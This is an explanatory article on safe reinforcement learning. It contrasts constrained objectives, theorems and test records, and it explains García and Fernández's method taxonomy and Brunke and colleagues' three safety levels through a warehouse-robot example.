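# Levels of safety assurance in reinforcement learning, and what "safe" means in the names of its methods

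## Reinforcement learning, safety limits and kinds of assurance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used it to reach superhuman play in Go and StarCraft, to control complex robots and to choose what social media users see. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also respect limits on harm while they learn, after they have learned, or both. The word "safe" has no single meaning in this literature, so two methods called safe may come with very different assurances.

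A warehouse robot, for example, might carry boxes along aisles where people also walk. At each step the agent observes a state, made up of the robot's position and speed, its load, and the distance to anyone nearby. It then picks an action, which is a command to the motors, and earns reward for progress towards a delivery. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A run, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one sequence of states and actions from start to end. This robot's runs last 1,000 steps.

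Runs of the same policy usually differ because the robot starts from a different place, people step out at different moments, and many policies choose actions partly at random. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the probability of a run as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state. The total reward of a run is therefore random. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of this reward, which is its average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

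### Why learning by trial is hazardous

If the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, and the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, a computer can work out the best policy without trying any actions, using methods known as dynamic programming. In most problems of interest the designer doesn't know how the environment will respond, so the agent has to act and see what happens. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically begin with random actions, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) points out, and even later the agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, and may be unsafe, to learn more about its surroundings. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes every interaction as a kind of exploration while the agent is uncertain about how the world responds, because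 the consequences of any action are then uncertain too.

Breaking a safety limit during training hardly matters in a simulator, since a simulated collision hurts nobody, but it matters a good deal in a factory. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses an industrial robot arm as its motivating case. An arm that learns to assemble a new product on the factory floor could damage itself or the plant, or injure the people working beside it. A claim of safety therefore needs to include when it applies. According to Vignola and colleagues, many algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged and may break the limit before then. That could be acceptable for a robot that trains in simulation and then starts work, provided the simulator resembles its workplace, but it is not acceptable for one that learns among people.

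Safety guarantees also face a logical obstacle, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot know which first action is harmless. Vignola and colleagues say that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics. Every guarantee in this field therefore depends on something the designer already knows or assumes.

### Cost, budget and the constrained problem

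Researchers usually state a safety limit mathematically by attaching a cost to breaking it. For the warehouse robot, each step spent closer to a person than a set distance adds 1 to the cost of the run and every other step adds 0, so the total for a run is a whole number between 0 and 1,000. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses this rule by default, adding 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses the same rule and defines the cost of an episode as its number of violations.

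Such a charge counts events, not harm. Unless the designer writes a finer rule, a step in which the robot is just inside the set distance adds 1, and so does a step in which it strikes someone. The budget is the total charge the designer allows.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons against subtracting the cost from the reward and letting the agent balance the two. First, the designer cannot tell in advance which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. Second, even if a fixed penalty eventually leads to a cautious policy, it does not enforce the limit during training. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which less cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Unlike a penalty, a budget can be set at that point.

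Recent tests support the worry about choosing a penalty. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on eight simulated environments at three levels of difficulty. One of them adds a fixed penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, by subtracting costs from the reward. Its average cost stayed under the threshold in seven of the eight environments at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which adjusts the weight on cost as it learns, stayed under the threshold in seven, eight and eight environments respectively, but failed to reach high rewards. Tuning the fixed penalty for each task might have improved its results, but a separate budget is meant to make that tuning unnecessary.

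The standard way to write the problem with a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. For runs of fixed length $T$ the problem reads:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .
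$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. A person has to choose $d$, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. In the warehouse robot example, $d$ is 25, the threshold that Tomilin and colleagues use.

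*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the total cost of one run from its expected value, and counts a policy as feasible when the expected value is within the threshold. This form of constraint does not limit the cost of any particular run, so Brunke and colleagues put it in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a method only encourages respect for the limit. The CMDP can also include stricter requirements, such as a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some amount, but Tomilin and colleagues judge that bounding the expected total is the most widely adopted approach.

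Many papers also discount costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count less. Discounting keeps sums finite when runs have no fixed end, and it does little harm when applied to reward. But when it is applied to safety costs with $\gamma = 0.99$, coming too close to a person at step 500 counts less than 0.7% as much as the same event at the start, although both are equally dangerous to the person. Runs of known length don't need discounting. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounting but report undiscounted costs, so the reported costs are not quite the quantity that the constraint limits.

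### What a neural network adds and takes away

Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can solve a small CMDP if the number of states is finite and the designer knows the transition probabilities. It finds the best policy that stays within the budget, and the policy's expected cost can be computed exactly for the given model.

This approach is impractical for the warehouse robot because the table would be too large. If ten sensor readings describe the robot's state and the designer rounds each to one of ten values, the table needs ten billion rows. A camera image would need vastly more. A neural network can instead compute an action, or an estimate of future reward or cost, directly from the readings, and it applies what the agent learned in one state to similar states. This ability to generalize lets deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with such networks,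 handle a wide range of problems. It still has limits. When Tomilin and colleagues trained agents from camera images instead of sensor readings, no method learned a meaningful policy in five of the eight environments.

The designer gives up an exact expected cost, because nobody can sum over all the runs of a large network policy, and estimates it from a sample of runs instead. To check a proposed update against the budget during training, the algorithm also needs the expected cost of a policy that has not yet run. It has to infer this cost from data that the old policy collected, which Achiam and colleagues describe as a known hard problem.

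Theoretical guarantees are also limited. Researchers have shown that many basic learning methods converge in simple settings, but Brunke and colleagues note that convergence remains a challenge in complex settings or where approximators such as neural networks replace the table. Bista's textbook on deep methods, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists as a common pitfall the assumption that convergence in the tabular case carries over to networks.

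### Objective, theorem and test record

A paper on safe reinforcement learning can offer up to three things: a training objective, a theorem and a test record. Readers have to distinguish them to know what "safe" means in the paper. The training objective is the problem the algorithm tries to solve, such as the CMDP above, but stating it does not guarantee that the algorithm will solve it. A theorem establishes that the policy has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. A test record shows what happened in a finite number of runs, usually simulated.

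*Constrained Policy Optimization* contains all of them and shows how far they can drift apart. Its objective is the CMDP. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update rule that provably keeps every successive policy within the budget, provided the starting policy is within it. The steps of this rule are too small to be practical, so they replace it with a rule that allows larger steps, for which they prove a weaker result. After each update the expected discounted cost is at most

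$$
d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},
$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the step and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The software then computes an approximation to this second rule.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound permits the expected discounted cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 100. When $\epsilon$ is above roughly 0.07, the permitted excess is therefore larger than any possible cost, so the theorem, though correct, rules out no policy.

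Achiam and colleagues found that Constrained Policy Optimization successfully enforced the constraints in their own simulated locomotion tasks. Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran it on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, with three training runs in each. It kept to the cost budget far less well than two Lagrangian methods that have no comparable proven bound on each update. They measured how far average cost exceeded the budget, on a scale where PPO without any constraint scores 1. Constrained Policy Optimization scored 0.593, while the Lagrangian methods scored 0.026 and 0.018 but earned much lower reward.

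Vignola and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. Their algorithm samples several models of how the environment might behave and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened cost constraint in all of them. They prove that, with high probability, the policy in every training episode has an expected cost within the budget. Because this bounds the average cost, a single run can still exceed the budget. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, under every model the designer regards as plausible at the start. It can also require a very large number of sampled models, though far fewer seemed to suffice in practice. The theorem covers models built from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. For the version that uses neural networks and scales to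 harder tasks, the evidence for safety is experimental.

Some assurances consist only of test results. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, is below 25. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, met this clear but modest criterion in two of the eight easiest environments. "Safe" here describes the outcome of a test, so a method can qualify as safe without any safety mechanism. Small samples can also mislead. When the same researchers repeated training with different random seeds, three runs gave a narrower margin of error than twenty on some tasks, only because the first few runs happened to agree.

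Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot announce that its policy is safe, with a budget of 25. They may mean that they trained it on the constrained problem, that they proved a bound on its expected cost under assumptions about how people move, or that it averaged fewer than 25 charged steps per run in a simulator. They may even mean that it will never come closer to a person than the set distance. What a worker who shares an aisle with the robot can expect in any single run depends on which of these the developers have shown.

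## García and Fernández's classification by method

In 2015 researchers had no established way to classify safe reinforcement learning methods. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed grouping them by the part of the learning process they change. They define the field broadly as learning policies that maximise the expected return (the total discounted reward of a run) in tasks where "reasonable system performance", respect for safety limits, or both matter, whether while the agent is learning, after it is deployed, or both.

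Each "and/or" allows three readings, so the definition has nine. One covers a warehouse robot trained only to perform reasonably once it starts work, even if nobody has set a limit on how close it may come to people. Another covers a robot that keeps its distance from people, starting with the first step of training. Under the definition, safety only has to be important in the task, so a method can count as safe reinforcement learning without making anything safe.

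The classification has two branches. Methods in one change the optimisation criterion, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Methods in the other keep the ordinary criterion and change how the agent explores.

| Branch | Group | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation criterion | Worst-case | Maximises the return in the worst outcome or under the worst model |
| Optimisation criterion | Risk-sensitive | Trades expected return against a measure of risk |
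| Optimisation criterion | Constrained | Maximises expected return among policies that meet stated limits |
| Optimisation criterion | Other | Uses measures from finance, such as value-at-risk |
| Exploration process | External knowledge | Gives the agent prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher |
| Exploration process | Risk-directed | Chooses exploratory actions with the help of a risk estimate |

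García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap, because an agent with a new criterion will also explore differently. The constrained group could have gone in either branch, since a constrained Markov decision process still maximises expected return. García and Fernández placed it with the methods that change the criterion because they decided that adding constraints changes the criterion enough.

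### The worst-case criterion

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return $\mathbb{E}_\pi(R)$, where $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. This criterion is risk-neutral, because it takes no account of how widely the return varies from run to run. The worst-case criterion replaces the average with the worst run:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}(R).
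$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under $\pi$. Each policy gets the score of its worst possible run, however unlikely, and the policy with the best score is chosen.

An example that García and Fernández take from Matthias Heger shows how far the two criteria can diverge. It has three states and two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$:

| | Expected return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
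| Policy $\pi$ | $311 + 2\gamma$ | $44 + 2\gamma$ |
| Policy $\mu$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ |

The term $2\gamma$ appears in every value, so the discount factor doesn't affect the choice. The risk-neutral criterion selects $\pi$, whose average return is higher by 1, while the worst-case criterion selects $\mu$, whose worst-case return is higher by 266. The average and worst-case returns of $\mu$ are equal, so its return never varies, and an agent that maximises expected return would give up that certainty to gain 1 on average.

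Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions and proposed an algorithm for the worst-case criterion, $\hat{Q}$-learning. It is a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. In the survey's notation the update is

$$
\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t),\; r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a}\hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a)\Big).
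$$

Because of the minimum, an estimate can fall but never rise. One bad outcome permanently lowers it, however rarely that outcome follows the action. The estimate also reflects only outcomes the agent has already experienced, so it can still be too optimistic during learning.

Such pessimism can itself be harmful. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a test by Chris Gaskett in which an agent had to walk near a cliff and its moves sometimes went astray. When it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square. Its estimates assumed that it would eventually fall whatever it did, so jumping at once avoided the penalties for the steps before the fall. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

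Heger proposed a softer version that ignores returns so low that they occur with a probability below a chosen $\alpha$. Gaskett proposed another that takes a weighted average of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, his agent was about as pessimistic as before, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

Another version of the criterion handles errors in the designer's model. The designer lists a set $P$ of models that might be true and maximises $\min_{p \in P}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}(R)$, the expected return under the least favourable one. This protects the average return against a wrong model, but a single run can still have a low return by chance. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues applies a similar idea to costs by requiring a policy to meet its constraint in every sampled model.

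### The risk-sensitive criterion

Risk-sensitive methods keep the average and adjust it for risk, with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how much risk matters. One form passes the return through an exponential function:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left(e^{\beta R}\right) \;=\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + O(\beta^2).
$$

When $\beta$ is negative, $e^{\beta R}$ grows quickly as the return falls, so runs with low returns dominate the average. The expansion on the right shows that for small $\beta$ this amounts to a penalty on variance. When $\beta$ is positive, the formula favours variance. García and Fernández's general definition reverses these signs, so readers need to check the convention in each paper.

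The other form subtracts a risk term directly:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \beta\,\omega\big).
$$

Here a positive $\beta$ makes the agent cautious, and $\omega$ is the designer's chosen measure of risk. It can be the variance of the return, as in Markowitz's portfolio theory. Mihatsch and Neuneier instead use the agent's prediction errors and give more weight to outcomes that are worse than expected.

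Variance is a questionable measure of danger because it penalises a surprisingly good run as much as a surprisingly bad one. García and Fernández add that it can understate the importance of rare but severe events.

### A danger that variance and worst cases miss

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, placed an agent on a board of six squares by six. E marks the 11 error states, which are the dangerous squares, and G marks the two goals:

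```
E . . . . G
E . . . . .
E . . . . .
E . . . . .
E G . . . .
E E E E E E
```

The agent tries to move up, down, left or right. With probability 0.21 it slips and goes in one of the other three directions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering an error state carries no explicit penalty, but it ends the run, so the agent can no longer earn the reward.

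The worst-case criterion gives every policy on this board the same score, whether the policy heads for the goals or straight for the danger. Whatever the agent intends, a sequence of slips could take it into an error state with a return of 0, so every policy has the same worst outcome.

Variance also fails to measure the risk of reaching an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki found that the return varies no more under a policy that takes the quickest route to an error state than under one that takes the quickest route to a goal. They give no variance figures for the grid, but an invented example illustrates the reason. Suppose a goal-seeking policy reaches a goal in 90% of runs and an error state in 10%, while an error-seeking policy reaches a goal in 2% and an error state in 98%. If reaching a goal is worth 0.8 after discounting and reaching an error state is worth 0, the variance is about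 0.058 for the goal-seeking policy and 0.013 for the error-seeking policy, whose return varies less because it nearly always fails.

With these numbers, the goal-seeking policy scores better under the risk-sensitive formula $\mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$ when $\beta$ is small, because its average return is much higher. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 16, the policy that enters the error states scores better, so a designer who keeps raising $\beta$ to make the agent more cautious would eventually send it into those states.

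Geibel and Wysotzki's answer was to measure the danger itself. They define the risk of a policy from a starting state $x$ as the probability that the run ever enters the set of error states $\Phi$, and they require that risk to stay below a threshold $\omega$:

$$
\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists i:\; x_i \in \Phi \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big) \le \omega .
$$

On the grid, they set the risk limit $\omega$ at 0.13. The policy with the highest value broke this limit from two ordinary squares, both next to the dangerous edge, where a slip can be enough to end the run. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from all 25 ordinary squares. From one square near the middle, it directed the agent toward the more distant goal in the safe corner. Its average value was 0.442, about 4% lower than the highest-value policy's 0.46. Their learning algorithm starts from the lowest-risk policy and gives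 reward more weight until the risk from some square would exceed the limit. On this grid, it found a policy between the two extremes that met the limit everywhere. They describe the algorithm as heuristic, and it has no performance guarantee in advance.

This probability can also be written as an expected cost. If entering an error state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run, the total cost of a run is either 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of failure. This equality requires that the cost occur at most once per run and not be discounted. The warehouse robot can incur a cost up to 1,000 times in a run, so its average cost can't be read as a probability in this way.

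Geibel and Wysotzki's second test, a simulated feed tank upstream of a distillation column, gives stronger evidence against using variance as a measure of risk. The reward depends only on how close the outflow stays to 0.8, while safety depends on keeping the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 earns the best possible return in every run, so its return has zero variance and the best possible worst case. But it ignores the tank level, which, on the inflow figures they list, would be above the upper limit at the fourth step in about three runs out of ten. They ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm on the tank and found that changing its risk parameter made no difference, because the return did not reflect the risk.

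García and Fernández reproduce the grid world in their survey and conclude from it that neither variance nor the worst outcome works as a general measure of risk. Both measures are calculated from the reward, which may not reflect danger.

### The constrained criterion

In a constrained criterion the designer can state the danger separately from the reward:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i \le \alpha_i \;\text{ for every } i .
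$$

Each $h_i$ is a function of the policy, and each $\alpha_i$ is its limit. For the warehouse robot's budget, $h$ is the expected total cost and $\alpha$ is 25. Some methods in the survey require the expected return to stay above a minimum, which García and Fernández call a "hard constraint" although it limits only an average. Others cap the variance of the return, or require a given probability that the agent can always get back to its starting state, which a helicopter cannot do after a crash. A system that the New York State tax department used to collect debts had legal, business and resource constraints.

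García and Fernández find that the approach suits risky tasks, since the agent searches only among policies that the designer considers acceptable. They list three drawbacks. The threshold is hard to choose, because a poor value makes the constraint too loose or too strict. The methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Many also tie risk to the return or its variance, which the grid world and tank examples show to be the wrong measures of risk.

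The short-term criticism is consistent with García and Fernández's remark elsewhere that constrained methods limit exploration to a safe space, if "safe" is read as meeting the constraint. Limits on expected return or variance do not bound the outcome of a single run, so an agent that explores only policies within those limits can still crash.

Most of the other methods with a changed criterion don't attempt safe exploration. García and Fernández say these methods are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, with little concern for safety during it. Even a well-chosen risk measure doesn't make exploration safe if the agent must learn it by trial. García and Fernández had already pointed this out about Geibel and Wysotzki's risk measure in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). The agent has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate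 the probability of reaching one, and in the tasks García and Fernández considered, these states were car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

A few remaining methods borrow criteria from finance, with mixed results. In one portfolio test, an agent that maximised a ratio of return to risk became so cautious that it almost never bought the asset that could default.

### Changing how the agent explores

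Methods in the exploration branch address safety during learning, which most modified optimality criteria do not ensure. An agent that explores at random has to enter a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful, so García and Fernández also conclude that the agent needs some external knowledge.

The simplest approach is to supply this knowledge before learning starts. The winners of the helicopter control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used an evolutionary method, which improves a population of policies by selection and small changes. Their first generation included neural networks that copied error-free teachers. This reduced crashes, but an agent that keeps exploring after a good start can still reach states that its initial knowledge doesn't cover. Demonstrations can also replace exploration altogether. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher flying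 a helicopter, built a model of its dynamics from the recordings and computed a policy from the model, so the learning took place offline. The quality of the demonstrations limits what such a policy can do, and the recordings contain no guidance for situations that the teacher never met.

A teacher who stays available can help in those situations. In García and Fernández's own method, the agent stores the states it has visited safely and takes the teacher's action when the nearest stored state is farther away than a set distance. They concede that by then it may be too late, and in a later version the chance of following the teacher rises gradually with distance. Alborz Geramifard and colleagues assume a function that marks every action in every state as safe or unsafe, and a teacher whose actions are safe. The agent takes its own action if the function marks it safe and the teacher's action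 otherwise. This method needs at least a partial model of the system and a correct description of the forbidden states. Other researchers rely on a person who watches the agent and intervenes when he or she thinks it necessary, in one case by pressing a button on a joystick. García and Fernández object that the same person may intervene on one occasion and not on another that looks almost identical.

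Risk-directed exploration needs no teacher. Law's agent scores each action by how unpredictable its outcome is and by its expected immediate reward, then combines this score with the action's long-term value to decide what to try. In her experiments on simulated cliffs, this could improve performance during learning compared with the standard way of choosing actions at random. The agent has to learn which actions are risky, so the method offers little protection in the first steps.

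### What the classification leaves out

García and Fernández compare most of their methods in a table by type of learning algorithm, size of the state and action spaces, form of risk and exploration strategy. The table doesn't show how often a method may break a limit, or whether anyone has proved that it won't. They raise this question only in passing. Among constrained methods, they distinguish constraints that the agent may never violate from chance constraints, which allow a stated probability of violation. Later they add that risk-directed exploration only biases the agent's choices, whereas constrained methods must satisfy their constraints, at least with a stated probability.

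As a result, methods in the same group can offer very different assurances. The group that uses teachers contains both the joystick and Geramifard's check on every action. Geramifard's check prevents every unsafe action if the check and the teacher are as good as he assumes, while the joystick's only assurance is the attention of the person holding it. The constrained group includes methods that limit an average and methods that limit a probability.

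Methods with similar aims can also fall into different groups. Geibel and Wysotzki formulate a constrained problem, with a cap on the probability of failure, but García and Fernández classify the method as risk-sensitive because its algorithm uses a weighted sum of return and risk. This classification helps a researcher who wants to know which part of the learning process to modify, though someone working beside the resulting machine would care more about the cap.

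## Brunke and colleagues' three safety levels

García and Fernández classified methods by the part of the learning process they change, while Brunke and colleagues graded them by how firmly they keep a robot within its limits. Their survey covers both reinforcement learning and control theory, the branch of engineering that designs controllers from mathematical models, and they wanted a vocabulary that both communities could use. They also had far more work to sort, estimating that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand since García and Fernández's survey.

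### The definitions

Brunke and colleagues describe a robot by an equation for how its state changes from one step to the next:

$$
x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).
$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is a random disturbance, such as a slippery patch of floor. Each safety limit $j$ has a function $c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)$ that is zero or negative when the robot stays within the limit and positive when it doesn't. If the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, $c$ can be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person. It is then −1.5 at 2 metres and 0.2 at 0.3 metres.

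Limits can apply to the state, as this one does, or to the action, such as the largest command a motor can take. Brunke and colleagues also count stability as a safety constraint. Roughly, a stable robot stays close to the position or path the designer intends, or returns to it after a disturbance.

They define the levels from the strongest to the weakest, and the equations below keep their numbering. At Safety Level III, the system satisfies every constraint at every step:

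$$
c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k \in \{0,\dots,N\} \text{ and all } j. \tag{3}
$$

$N$ is the length of the run. The disturbance appears inside the function, so the inequality has to hold whichever disturbance occurs.

At Safety Level II, the system satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability:

$$
\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } j, \qquad 0 < p^j < 1. \tag{4}
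$$

The designer can choose a different $p^j$ for each limit, perhaps 0.999 for the distance from people and 0.95 for staying in the correct lane. The requirement applies to each step separately, so the probability of getting through all 1,000 steps without a violation can be much lower than $p^j$. Brunke and colleagues note that setting $p^j$ to 1 turns Equation 4 into the hard constraint of Equation 3.

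At Safety Level I, the system only encourages constraint satisfaction, and the survey gives two ways to do this. One is to relax each limit by an amount $\epsilon_j$, called a slack, and to charge for it:

$$
c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \ge 0. \tag{5}
$$

The optimiser chooses the slack together with the policy and incurs a penalty that is zero only if every slack is zero, so it can break a limit whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty. As the equation is written, one slack covers all the steps, so it must be as large as the worst violation. If the robot comes within 0.3 metres of someone, the slack is at least 0.2, whether the robot stays there for one step or for a hundred.

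The other way is to bound the expected total cost:

$$
J_{c^j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\right] \le d_j. \tag{6}
$$

This is the constraint of a constrained Markov decision process, with $d_j$ as the budget. It belongs to the lowest level, even though it looks stricter than a penalty and researchers can sometimes prove that an algorithm satisfies it. Equations 3 and 4 apply to every step, while Equation 6 applies only to a total over the steps, averaged over the runs.

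Equation 6 also needs a suitable cost function. Suppose the robot spends 900 steps at 1.5 metres from the nearest person and 100 steps at 0.1 metres. If $c$ is 0.5 minus the distance, the first group adds −900 and the second adds 40, for a total of −860. If every run went this way, the policy would meet a budget of zero despite 100 violations per run, because the steps at a safe distance would offset the violations. A cost of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, as in the warehouse example, prevents this. With that cost and a budget of zero, the expected total stays within budget only if violations have probability zero, which is practically Level III. The robot is so far below that level because its budget is 25.

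Brunke and colleagues add that one system often mixes levels. Limits on actions are typically hard constraints, while limits on the state may be soft. For example, the warehouse robot's software could keep every motor command within the permitted range, which is a Level III assurance for the motors, while a penalty only discourages the robot from approaching people. Its developers could truthfully say that it satisfies hard constraints, but a worker couldn't tell from this how much distance the robot will keep. A level therefore describes a single constraint rather than the whole system.

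### How the designer's knowledge affects the level

All of these equations refer to the real robot, whose dynamics the designer only partly knows. Brunke and colleagues split the true dynamics into a prior model, available from the start, and an unknown remainder, which the system must learn from data. They sort the methods into three families, and the amount of prior knowledge largely explains the safety level each family reaches.

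| Family | Prior knowledge | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory with learned dynamics | A model of the robot and assumptions about its errors | II or III |
| Reinforcement learning that encourages safety | Usually no model of the robot | I |
| Certification of a learned controller | A model of the robot, sometimes with a known safe backup controller | II or III |

Tube-based model predictive control, an established technique from control theory, shows how a model can support a Level III guarantee. Model predictive control uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again. The tube-based version assumes that all disturbances and model errors lie within a known set. As long as they do, a second controller keeps the real robot within a fixed distance of the planned path, in a region called the tube. The planner tightens the limits by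 that distance. If the robot can stray up to 0.1 metres from its path and must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, the planner keeps the path at least 0.6 metres away from them.

This guarantee makes the robot cautious. A designer who knows little about the disturbances has to assume a large set, which produces a wide tube and leaves the robot little room to operate. Learning can reduce this caution. In robust adaptive model predictive control, data from the robot rule out some possible values of its unknown parameters, so the tube shrinks while the constraints stay at Level III. Other methods learn the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process. Its estimated range contains the true dynamics only with high probability, so these methods reach Level II.

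The certification methods begin with a controller that may have learned nothing about safety, and they correct its actions. A safety filter, also called a shield, looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the learned controller proposes:

$$
u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} \in \Omega_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every disturbance in the assumed set.}
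$$

The safe set $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ has to be smaller than the set of states that satisfy the limit. A robot moving quickly towards a person 0.6 metres away satisfies a limit of 0.5 metres at that moment, but it may be unable to brake in time. For every state in $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$, there must be an action that keeps the robot in the set whatever disturbance occurs.

A control barrier function $B$ can describe such a set. It is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the method allows only actions for which the rate at which $B$ falls is no greater than its current value ($\dot{B} \ge -B$). Suppose that the robot can change its speed instantly and that $B$ is its distance from a person who is standing still, minus 0.5 metres. When $B$ is 2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. When $B$ is half a metre, the limit is half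 a metre per second, and when $B$ is zero, the robot may not approach at all.

To apply this rule, the filter needs a model of how each action will change $B$. Brunke and colleagues warn that if a system learns this model incorrectly, the filter can certify an unsafe action. Methods that allow for a known bound on the model's error can reach Level III, and methods that estimate the error statistically reach Level II.

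Brunke and colleagues place reinforcement learning methods, which usually start without a model of the robot, at Level I. These include Constrained Policy Optimization, which they describe as achieving "near constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Its constraint is on expected total cost, so even its theoretical bound doesn't move it to a higher level. Other methods use Lyapunov functions, a tool control engineers use to prove stability, to replace the limit on a whole run with conditions on individual states. These methods also remain at Level I, because they need a starting policy that already satisfies the constraint and the quantity they ultimately limit is still the expected total cost.

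Safety critics, which are learned estimates of the future cost or probability of failure after an action, are harder to place among the three levels. In SQRL, one of the methods the survey covers, the critic learns from labels that mark whether a state is unsafe. It predicts the probability that the rest of the run will fail and filters out actions for which that probability is too high. Recovery RL adds a separate policy that takes over when the critic rejects an action. Conservative Safety Critics trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure and includes a proof that each policy update is safe by the method's own definition.

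In operation, a safety critic works much like a safety filter, since both check a proposed action and can have it replaced. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless say that safety critics can provide only Level I, because the critic's check relies on a value learned without a model. Someone assessing the warehouse robot's safety level would therefore need to know how the component decides which actions are dangerous, not only that it blocks them.

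### Three demonstrations

Brunke and colleagues ran one method from each family in simulated environments they built for the purpose. They say the results are not meant to rank the approaches, and they do not assign a level to any of the demonstrations. The results still help show what the levels mean in practice.

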